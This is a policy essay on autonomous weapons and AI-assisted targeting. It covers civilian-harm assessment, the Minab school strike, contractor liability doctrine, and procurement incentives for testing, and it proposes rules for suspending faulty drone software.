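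A drone doesn't get frightened or tired, it can carry a much smaller warhead than an aircraft's bomb, and it can call off an attack without endangering a pilot. If an early version already makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, holding it back until it is perfect could lead to more civilian deaths. Ramos accepts that AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports that day, and that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude. But Ramos opposes letting them decide in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to judge intent and context among civilians.

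To check the claim that a new weapon spares civilians, testers can show the same scenes, with many civilians in them, to the weapon and to trained crews using existing weapons, then count the errors of each. Once the new weapon is in use, independent assessors would need to investigate strikes by both with equal effort. Otherwise the new weapon might look safer only because its strikes are in places where nobody reports deaths.

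The number of attacks matters too. An army that makes 100 attacks a month and gets one in 50 wrong makes two wrong attacks a month. If a cheaper weapon halves the error rate but leads the army to make 1,000 attacks a month, ten will be wrong. The increase might still be defensible if the extra attacks ended the fighting sooner, so assessors should also compare civilian harm with the number of military targets destroyed.

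The evidence so far is thin. Shabibi found no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces began using it in December 2017, and reports that harm rose. But it remains classified which strikes Maven supported, and the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so this doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The Department of War reports that an AI assistant cut the time staff took to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in one exercise. That would be valuable in a fast campaign, but the figure doesn't measure how accurate the validation was.

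### How the Pentagon learns of civilian harm

DoD Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), sets the Pentagon's policy on finding and responding to civilian harm. Federal law requires such a policy, including a public way to submit allegations and procedures for learning from them. The instruction was meant to carry out an August 2022 action plan with 133 actions. Assessors decide whether it is "more likely than not" that an operation harmed civilians, a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

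The system was incomplete even before the cuts. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025. But hiring was slow, the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and test users found a planned database of harm reports unusable.

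In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or sharply cutting the Civilian Protection Center. The Army's proposal would also have scrapped the instruction. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials had already stopped much of the work. The Army ended funding for the database, which was due to start in October 2025, and the steering committee stopped meeting. The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September.

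The DoD Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the centre still had full-time staff, as the law requires, and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. He expected a review of the policy to finish by 31 December 2026.

In August, ProPublica reported that Hegseth had cut the civilian-protection programme against the advice of every top commander polled. The options were to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office near the Pentagon, or eliminate the programme (Fadel, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, wrote that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

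The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* calls for abolishing both the action plan and the instruction, on the grounds that enemies cause civilian harm by starting wars unlawfully, targeting civilians and using human shields. Even someone who accepts that argument should want to know when a drone attacks the wrong truck, because misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties, as military officials told the Inspector General.

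The public also gets less information. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty figures and harm assessments for its airstrikes in 2025, according to a report archived by Airwars. The Pentagon reported that US operations killed 153 civilians that year, but its count left out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

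Since 9 June 2026, officials may not publicly cite as authoritative any casualty figures from groups the United States lists as terrorist organisations, or from sources relying on them. If they have no credible figure, they must say they can't give an assessment (the Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026)). The memo's concern that such groups inflate or hide deaths for their own benefit is fair. The rule covers only public statements, so an assessor can still check a hospital's list privately. Developers should make sure their assessors do, because in territory that such a group controls, the local hospital may have the first evidence that a drone selected the wrong target.

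### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The lowest count of children killed is 120. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

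The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release of the findings before the midterm elections on 3 November (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). There was no sign of a release by early December.

Public information about AI's role in the Minab school strike comes mainly from Bloomberg's reporting, not from a published inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Its headline goes further than those findings by mentioning only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired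 general, believes that a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as unresolved.

None of these accounts describes an autonomous engagement. A Tomahawk fired at a building flies to a location people have given it. If Bloomberg is right, software recommended a target and people approved it. Directive 3000.09's senior review would not have applied to software that only recommends targets.

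Minab is therefore poor evidence about how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong target, but it is relevant to how errors spread. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed and the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. An accurate model using an outdated record will recommend the wrong building with confidence, and a drone that searches for targets listed in the same record could make the same mistake.

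Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not guarantee control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*) reports that critics' concern extends beyond weapons that choose their own targets. If an officer has twenty seconds to approve a recommendation and checks it against the same record that produced it, the approval adds almost no protection against error. A recent photograph and the time to look at it would add much more.

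Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This could help if the software compares old records with new images and flags buildings that have changed. It would help far less if the software relied on the same outdated images as the system it was checking, because the two would tend to agree.

### Putting civilians back into the loop

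Developers can start with the test scenes. Tests of a drone meant for a farming valley should include civilian vehicles in roughly the numbers it will encounter there, such as trucks with canvas covers and tractors parked beside armoured vehicles. Testers can use remotely driven vehicles, dummies and recorded video, so nobody has to stand in the drone's path. The scenes should also include figures who might look like fighters on camera, such as farmers carrying tools or a group of men digging a ditch.

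Testers should record how many people each error would have killed, and should set a much stricter limit on mistaken attacks against occupied vehicles and people on foot than on those against empty property. A drone that meets its overall error limit but fails the stricter one should not fly near inhabited places.

Once a weapon is in use, every allegation of civilian harm should get a number, a deadline and a named assessor from outside the unit. The weapon's log must record the time, place and software version of each attack so the assessor can match the allegation to a strike. People nearby need a way to report harm in their own language, and aid groups and journalists can pass on reports from those who can't report harm themselves. Without the cancelled database, each weapons programme would have to keep these records itself or persuade the Pentagon to revive a shared system. The engineers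 should receive every finding, including those the Pentagon keeps from the public.

Officials should also write the rule for withdrawing a version before any unit takes it into combat. It might look like this.

| Event | What happens the same day | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A harm report matches a logged strike | Engineers remove the strike's pictures from training and test sets | The assessor establishes what the drone hit |
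| Several matched reports involve one type of target | Operators must choose every target of that type | Engineers reproduce the error and show that they have corrected it |
| The drone more likely than not chose a civilian target by itself | All units stop using that version's autonomous mode | A corrected version passes new tests and any legal review it needs |
| Assessors have examined fewer strikes than the agreed minimum | Operators must choose all targets | The assessors catch up |

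An enemy might send false reports to get an effective weapon withdrawn. Requiring each report to match a logged strike removes many of them, and the early restrictions are mild, so a false report does the unit little harm. The Civilian Protection Center has experience with this problem because it advised Central Command on how far to trust local organisations' reports during the command's 2025 campaign in Yemen.

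The last row may be the hardest for a unit to accept, because it restricts a weapon that nobody has complained about. But a version with no harm reports may still have killed people whose relatives had no way to report it. The unit can find out only from the assessors' sample, so it has to make time for the checks if it wants to keep the autonomous mode.

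## How liability and contract rules shape what developers test

Testing a drone among civilian trucks costs its maker money, and discovering that the drone attacks them costs much more. Government testers run some trials whether or not the company wants them, but the company decides how many others to run and how hard to look for faults. That decision depends partly on who pays when a fault is found early, and on whether anyone can make the company pay for one found only after someone dies.

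### Who can make a weapons maker pay

An American soldier injured by a faulty weapon usually can't sue the government, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members have no claim against it for injuries that arise from their service. Injured soldiers can receive disability benefits, and they or their families can still sue the manufacturer, normally under state law.

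As a customer, the Pentagon can reject a weapon, withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from new ones. The Justice Department can sue a company that obtained public money by fraud, and an employee who knows of the fraud can start such a case on the government's behalf. Foreign civilians hurt in combat have almost no way to claim compensation from an American manufacturer.

### The helicopter hatch

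The leading case on soldiers' claims is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. The escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut underwater, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

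By five votes to four, the justices agreed that a military contractor can have a defence against such claims. The law that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims over officials' policy choices, and Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a weapon's design is a choice of this kind, because officials have to trade safety against combat effectiveness. If families could sue the contractor over the same choice, contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying anyway. State law therefore can't make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

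1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The first two conditions ensure that an official, and not only the contractor, considered the disputed feature. Scalia added the third because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers, since reporting one might upset the contract and hiding it would carry no penalty.

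Boyle's father had asked for a stricter rule, which another appeals court had adopted. Under that rule, a contractor that took a real part in the design would be protected only if it had warned officials of the risks and of any alternative designs it reasonably knew about, and they had clearly chosen to go ahead regardless. The majority thought this would discourage contractors from helping with design, since they could be liable for any defect they missed. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the majority's defence would cover even a blatant and easily corrected defect "so long as the contractor missed it". The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had weighed the evidence.

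### What it costs to find out

Brennan's objection is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a company can run a $1 million test that has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a fault, which would cost $10 million to correct. If the fault exists and nobody corrects it, it has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a $200 million claim. These are the company's average costs under two rules.

| What the company does | If it answers only for dangers it knew of | If it also answers for dangers it should have found |
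|---|---|---|
| Tests, and corrects any fault | $3 million | $3 million |
| Tests, and hides any fault | $5 million | $5 million |
| Doesn't test | Nothing | $4 million |

Testing costs $1 million plus a 20 per cent chance of spending $10 million. Hiding a known fault is the worst choice under either rule, so the third condition works as Scalia intended once a company has a test result. But under the first rule it's cheapest never to run the test, which leaves the victims to bear the $4 million of expected harm.

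After a bad result, the company can also tell the Pentagon. If officials decide to field the drone as it is, the company has spent only $1 million and keeps its defence. It might not count on this, since officials could instead demand a repair at its expense or buy from a competitor.

The stricter rule doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the chance of a claim were 5 per cent instead of 10, skipping the test would cost only $2 million on average, and a company that considered only money would skip it. Claims are unlikely when the people a weapon might hurt can't bring them.

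### Claims from combat

After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and several companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, blaming design defects for the misidentification. The Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992) upheld the dismissal of both claims. Congress has kept the government's immunity for "combatant activities" in time of war, and the judges held that this covers undeclared wars. They thought Congress didn't want troops to worry about lawsuits in battle, saw little sense in compensating only a few of war's many innocent victims, and doubted that Americans wanted to punish service members for such mistakes.

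The Ninth Circuit protected the companies, which had no immunity of their own, because in its view neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom American forces direct force in an authorised action. The judges therefore didn't need to ask what the companies had known, including what RCA, a defendant, had heard from its own engineer about the ship's display. According to a concurring judge, the government paid the victims' estates without acknowledging wrongdoing.

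On this reasoning, the maker of a drone that mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck owes the farmer nothing, at least if American forces launched the drone in an authorised attack. The farmer's lawyer could reply that no person directed force at that truck, because the software chose it. But the crew of the Vincennes didn't mean to attack an airliner either, and the judges said it made no difference whether forces hit their intended target.

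A newer Supreme Court case, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), has left contractors less protected from lawsuits. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan set off a bomb that killed five people and severely injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. Six justices allowed Hencely's lawsuit to continue, holding that working in a war zone doesn't protect a contractor from state law if the government neither ordered nor authorised the conduct in question. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, feared that trials would expose sensitive documents and put commanders' wartime decisions before juries.

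It's uncertain how much of the Ninth Circuit's rule survives. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists the District of Columbia and Third Circuits among the courts whose tests no longer stand, but doesn't mention the Vincennes case. A court could accept Hencely's claim and still reject the passengers', because he was an American soldier endangered by the contractor's carelessness and they were in the path of an American missile. But a passenger's relative could now argue that no official ordered or approved a targeting fault, so protecting the manufacturer doesn't protect any military decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could settle the matter by law, in either direction.

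For now, a company's lawyers have much more reason to worry about a drone that injures its crew than about one that attacks the wrong village. If the lawyers influence the test budget, more of it will go to crew safety than to preventing targeting errors.

### Weapons bought off the shelf

Many newer firms develop drones with their own money and offer the Pentagon a finished product. Such products fit the first condition of the contractor's defence badly. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and receives ones whose hatches happen to open outwards. The government has no real interest in that feature, so the maker gets no protection. The Supreme Court repeated in Hencely's case that the defence generally doesn't cover stock models or defects that the government's specifications didn't address.

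The best-known recent example is a double-ended earplug that 3M and a firm it had bought sold to the US military. A company had designed the plug before the Pentagon began buying it. In 2018 3M paid $9.1 million to settle allegations that the makers knew the plugs could loosen without the wearer noticing and hadn't told the military. In 2020 a federal judge in Florida ruled that 3M couldn't use the contractor's defence. In 2023 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the claims of service members and veterans, without admitting liability.

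Most drone orders will fall somewhere between a stock model and a design that officials have reviewed in detail. The Pentagon might specify range, payload and resistance to jamming. Scalia's example of this kind of order was an air conditioner with a stated cooling capacity. A state can still require a safety feature on it because the maker can easily provide both. If an order doesn't specify how the drone's software should treat friendly vehicles, the maker would probably be liable to a soldier whom the drone attacked.

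The maker would have a better defence if officials examined the weapon, asked for changes and accepted in writing a maximum error rate for each kind of vehicle. The officials would have to examine it properly. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the deaths of five Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court refused to count signatures on drawings as approval when officials hadn't properly reviewed the design.

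It is unclear what a precise specification of learned software would look like. Nobody can specify millions of parameters by hand, so officials would have to approve the training data, the procedure and the test limits instead. Frequent releases also make the second condition harder to meet. If officials approved version 4 and version 7 behaves differently, the maker may struggle to show that the drone in the accident conformed to the approved specification. Lower courts have had to consider whether the defence covers manufacturing defects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*. A bad training run could plausibly count as either a design defect or a manufacturing defect.

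Injured people also have trouble proving who was at fault. Boyle's father had a second claim, that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the flight controls. The appeals court rejected it because he hadn't shown that the company's work, rather than the Navy's, caused the malfunction. A family may face the same difficulty if a unit retrains or modifies its drones overnight. The case could depend on the version log, so an honest maker has one more reason to keep a good one.

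### Why companies test anyway

Unlike the invented company in the table, which cared only about lawsuits, real companies also want the next order. In a case over the cancelled A-12 attack aircraft, Scalia called defence contractors "repeat players" with "a strong incentive to behave", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Frivolous Lawsuits*. This incentive may be even stronger for a start-up that depends on one product. But a company's reputation suffers only from failures that the customer sees, so the incentive works well for preventing crashes but poorly for preventing attacks on the wrong targets. It's also weaker when the Pentagon has no other supplier.

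Under the False Claims Act, a US fraud law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a company that certifies test results without checking them takes a serious risk. But the act doesn't require a company to run tests that its contract doesn't mention.

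Government testing may be the strongest influence, because a company that skips a test may still learn of the fault later. Suppose government testers would catch the invented fault nine times in ten, and that correcting it so late would cost $30 million. Skipping the early test would then cost the company $5.4 million on average, compared with $3 million for testing early, even if it were never liable for unknown dangers. If the testers caught the fault only one time in three, skipping the test would cost $2 million on average and would again be the less expensive choice. The 2025 cuts to the operational test office may therefore reduce testing inside companies too, although nobody has measured this.

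### What the contract pays for

Payment for demonstrations suits small drones, and the Drone Dominance Program relies on open competitions. Competitions favour firms with working hardware over firms that write good proposals. They encourage firms to test speed, range and hits in the conditions the judges are likely to choose. They give firms little reason to look for rare mistakes, because a drone that attacks the wrong thing on average one flight in 50 has a two-in-three chance of completing 20 competition flights without making that mistake.

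A contest can mislead buyers, as it did with the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Ford Aerospace won the contract in 1981 after a shoot-off between two companies' prototypes. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion, because tests had shown little improvement over existing weapons. Competition organisers could reduce this problem by adding unannounced decoys and civilian vehicles, and by paying companies a small bounty for each serious fault they report in their own drones, as software firms pay outsiders who find security holes.

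Under a fixed price, the maker pays for every extra test and repair out of its own profit. This discourages waste and encourages the tests that the contract requires for payment. But the maker pays to correct a fault found before delivery, while the government may pay to correct one found years later, unless a warranty covers it. The government had better terms for Boeing's KC-46 tanker aircraft. Boeing accepted a fixed-price development contract in 2011 and has since lost more than $7 billion on the programme. The Air Force took the first tanker in 2019 with known faults, including a camera system that could prevent the crew from noticing when the refuelling boom scraped another aircraft. The Air Force could withhold up to $28 million per aircraft, and Boeing had to correct the cameras at its own expense, but crews still had to fly with the faults.

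If the government reimburses costs, the maker loses nothing by testing and may test thoroughly, but it also has little reason to finish. That drawback seems worth accepting during the early search for target-recognition errors, when nobody can predict how many there will be.

Prototype agreements, which lawyers call "other transactions", are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. If a company won the agreement competitively and completed the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can give it the production order without another competition. This encourages frequent trials with users, but it also gives the company a reason to negotiate an easy definition of success, and officials who want the product quickly may not resist.

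Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles for the Army followed this route, from a prototype agreement in 2018 to a production agreement in March 2021 worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The Army had let soldiers try successive versions and give feedback, but it committed itself to production before the most realistic test, an operational test in 2022. Many soldiers in that test reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The Pentagon's inspector general warned that year that the Army could waste the money if soldiers didn't accept the goggles. Anduril took over the programme in 2025.

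Rights to test data influence testing less directly. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses, the government can use and share the results of any test the contract specifies. It generally has no such right to the results of tests a company paid for itself, and in a prototype agreement the parties negotiate data rights from scratch. So a company that has run thousands of private test flights can show officials only the best ones. Some secrecy is fair, because competitors could learn a lot from a full log. Officials could ask for access limited to government reviewers and make the complete log a condition of payment.

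Handing over a log also affects liability, because a company might argue that mentioning a danger somewhere in 10,000 pages counted as a warning. Contracts should require a short list of known dangers, signed by an engineer, to prevent later disputes over who knew what.

### When the maker finds a fault in a weapon already in use

In June 2026 the White House told agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The same memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09.

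The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. The directive also covers their work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls this a demand for no "kill switches" in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Horowitz. Troops can hardly plan an attack around a drone that its manufacturer could switch off. Government approval also stops a company from quietly replacing a tested model with an untested one.

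The difficulty comes when the company discovers on a Friday night that its latest release makes drones dive on buses. A software firm would return every device to the previous version within minutes. The drone maker has to find an official with the authority to approve the change, and drones could be flying in the meantime. The contract can settle the procedure in advance by naming a duty officer who can suspend the software at any hour, setting a deadline for a reply, and pre-approving a return to the last tested version. The government would still control the suspension, so the arrangement should satisfy the memorandum. Prototypes on a test range seem to fall outside the clause, because no troops depend on them for a mission yet.

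Built-in limits, such as software that won't attack outside a marked area, need the same care because they prevent some uses of the weapon. If officials knew of the limit and approved it, the maker hasn't taken any power from them. Written approval also helps the maker meet the first condition of the contractor's defence.

Companies may still wonder whether repeated warnings could look like a pattern of bad conduct. Reporting a fault doesn't prevent anyone from using the weapon, so on a fair reading it shouldn't count. Refusing to supply an update for a purpose the company considers unsafe is harder to classify. Lawyers expect the contract wording to matter. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jessica Tillipman, a federal procurement specialist, was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause". Crowell & Moring's *National Security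 Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, also predicts that the policy will become contract requirements. Both sides would benefit from a clause stating that good-faith warnings and recommendations to limit use can't be grounds for termination.

### The Anthropic dispute

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Nguyen, Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". In February and March 2026 President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

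Anthropic brought two cases because the government had used two different statutes, as the company explained in a court brief (Anthropic, 2026). The cases had opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's record "slim" (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). She found that the government had retaliated against a critic and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

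On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

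The government reasonably wants to know that a system will work when troops need it, and a company reasonably wants to be able to refuse work it objects to. The courts haven't decided who should set the limits on military AI. A weapons maker with doubts about a particular use may do better to express them in terms of test evidence. For example, it could report that it has no results for the software in cities, which gives officials useful information and leaves the decision with the government.

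### Whether punishing failure teaches companies to hide it

Defenders of fail-fast development often argue that punishing a company for the failures it discloses will lead it to disclose fewer. The table supports them up to a point. If officials cut an order after every bad result, testing becomes more expensive for the company than in the example, and the company has more reason not to test. Plaintiffs' lawyers add to the pressure, because a company's own test records are often their best evidence.

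A buyer has to be able to reject a weapon that keeps failing, so it can't promise to ignore every failure. It can instead separate tests meant for learning from those meant for judging. Failures that a company reports during development wouldn't count against it when officials compare bids, but the results of independent tests on the finished version would count in full. The company would then have a reason to find its faults early, because the independent testers would look for them later.

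Aviation has a well-known system of protected reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, removed the names and published the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the regulator can still act on what it learns elsewhere. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people trust the system but not how many accidents it has prevented.

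This would work well for engineers and test crews but less well for companies, because a company may have an order worth billions at stake, where a pilot has a licence. So few firms make autonomous weapons that removing a name might not hide who sent a report. The armed forces' own accident investigations are a closer model. They run a confidential safety inquiry, in which witnesses can speak freely, separately from the legal inquiry that gathers evidence for blame and claims. A similar channel for drone makers could keep a report out of court while still letting anyone use the same facts if they established them independently.

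A duty to report would cover companies that wouldn't report voluntarily. American car makers have to tell the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The duty in military contracts has been narrower. In 2019 federal buyers adopted a clause requiring suppliers to report certain counterfeit and non-conforming parts, but it wouldn't cover a drone that meets its specification and still attacks buses. A duty for autonomous weapons should cover any behaviour that could kill someone the operator didn't mean to attack. On its own, that duty would have the same weakness as the third condition in Boyle's case, because a company can't report a danger it never looked for.

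The third remedy is to hold companies liable for hidden failures but not for disclosed ones. Existing law already partly does this for weapons built to government specifications, and Congress could extend the protection to commercial drones if the maker had run an agreed set of tests. A company that skipped an agreed test would be treated as if it knew what the test would have found. In the invented example, not testing would then cost the company $4 million. If the Pentagon also paid half the cost of correcting any disclosed fault, testing would cost the company $2 million. Paying the whole cost would tempt companies to deliver careless work and bill for the repairs. The government can already agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, and it could require the same tests in return.

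A rule that protects companies when they report faults also needs to compensate victims. If officials field a weapon despite a reported fault, an injured soldier can sue neither the company nor the government. Because the officials accepted the risk on the soldier's behalf, the government should pay for the harm. It should also pay foreign civilians, as it did after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The cost would then appear in the budget of the department that decided the fault was acceptable.
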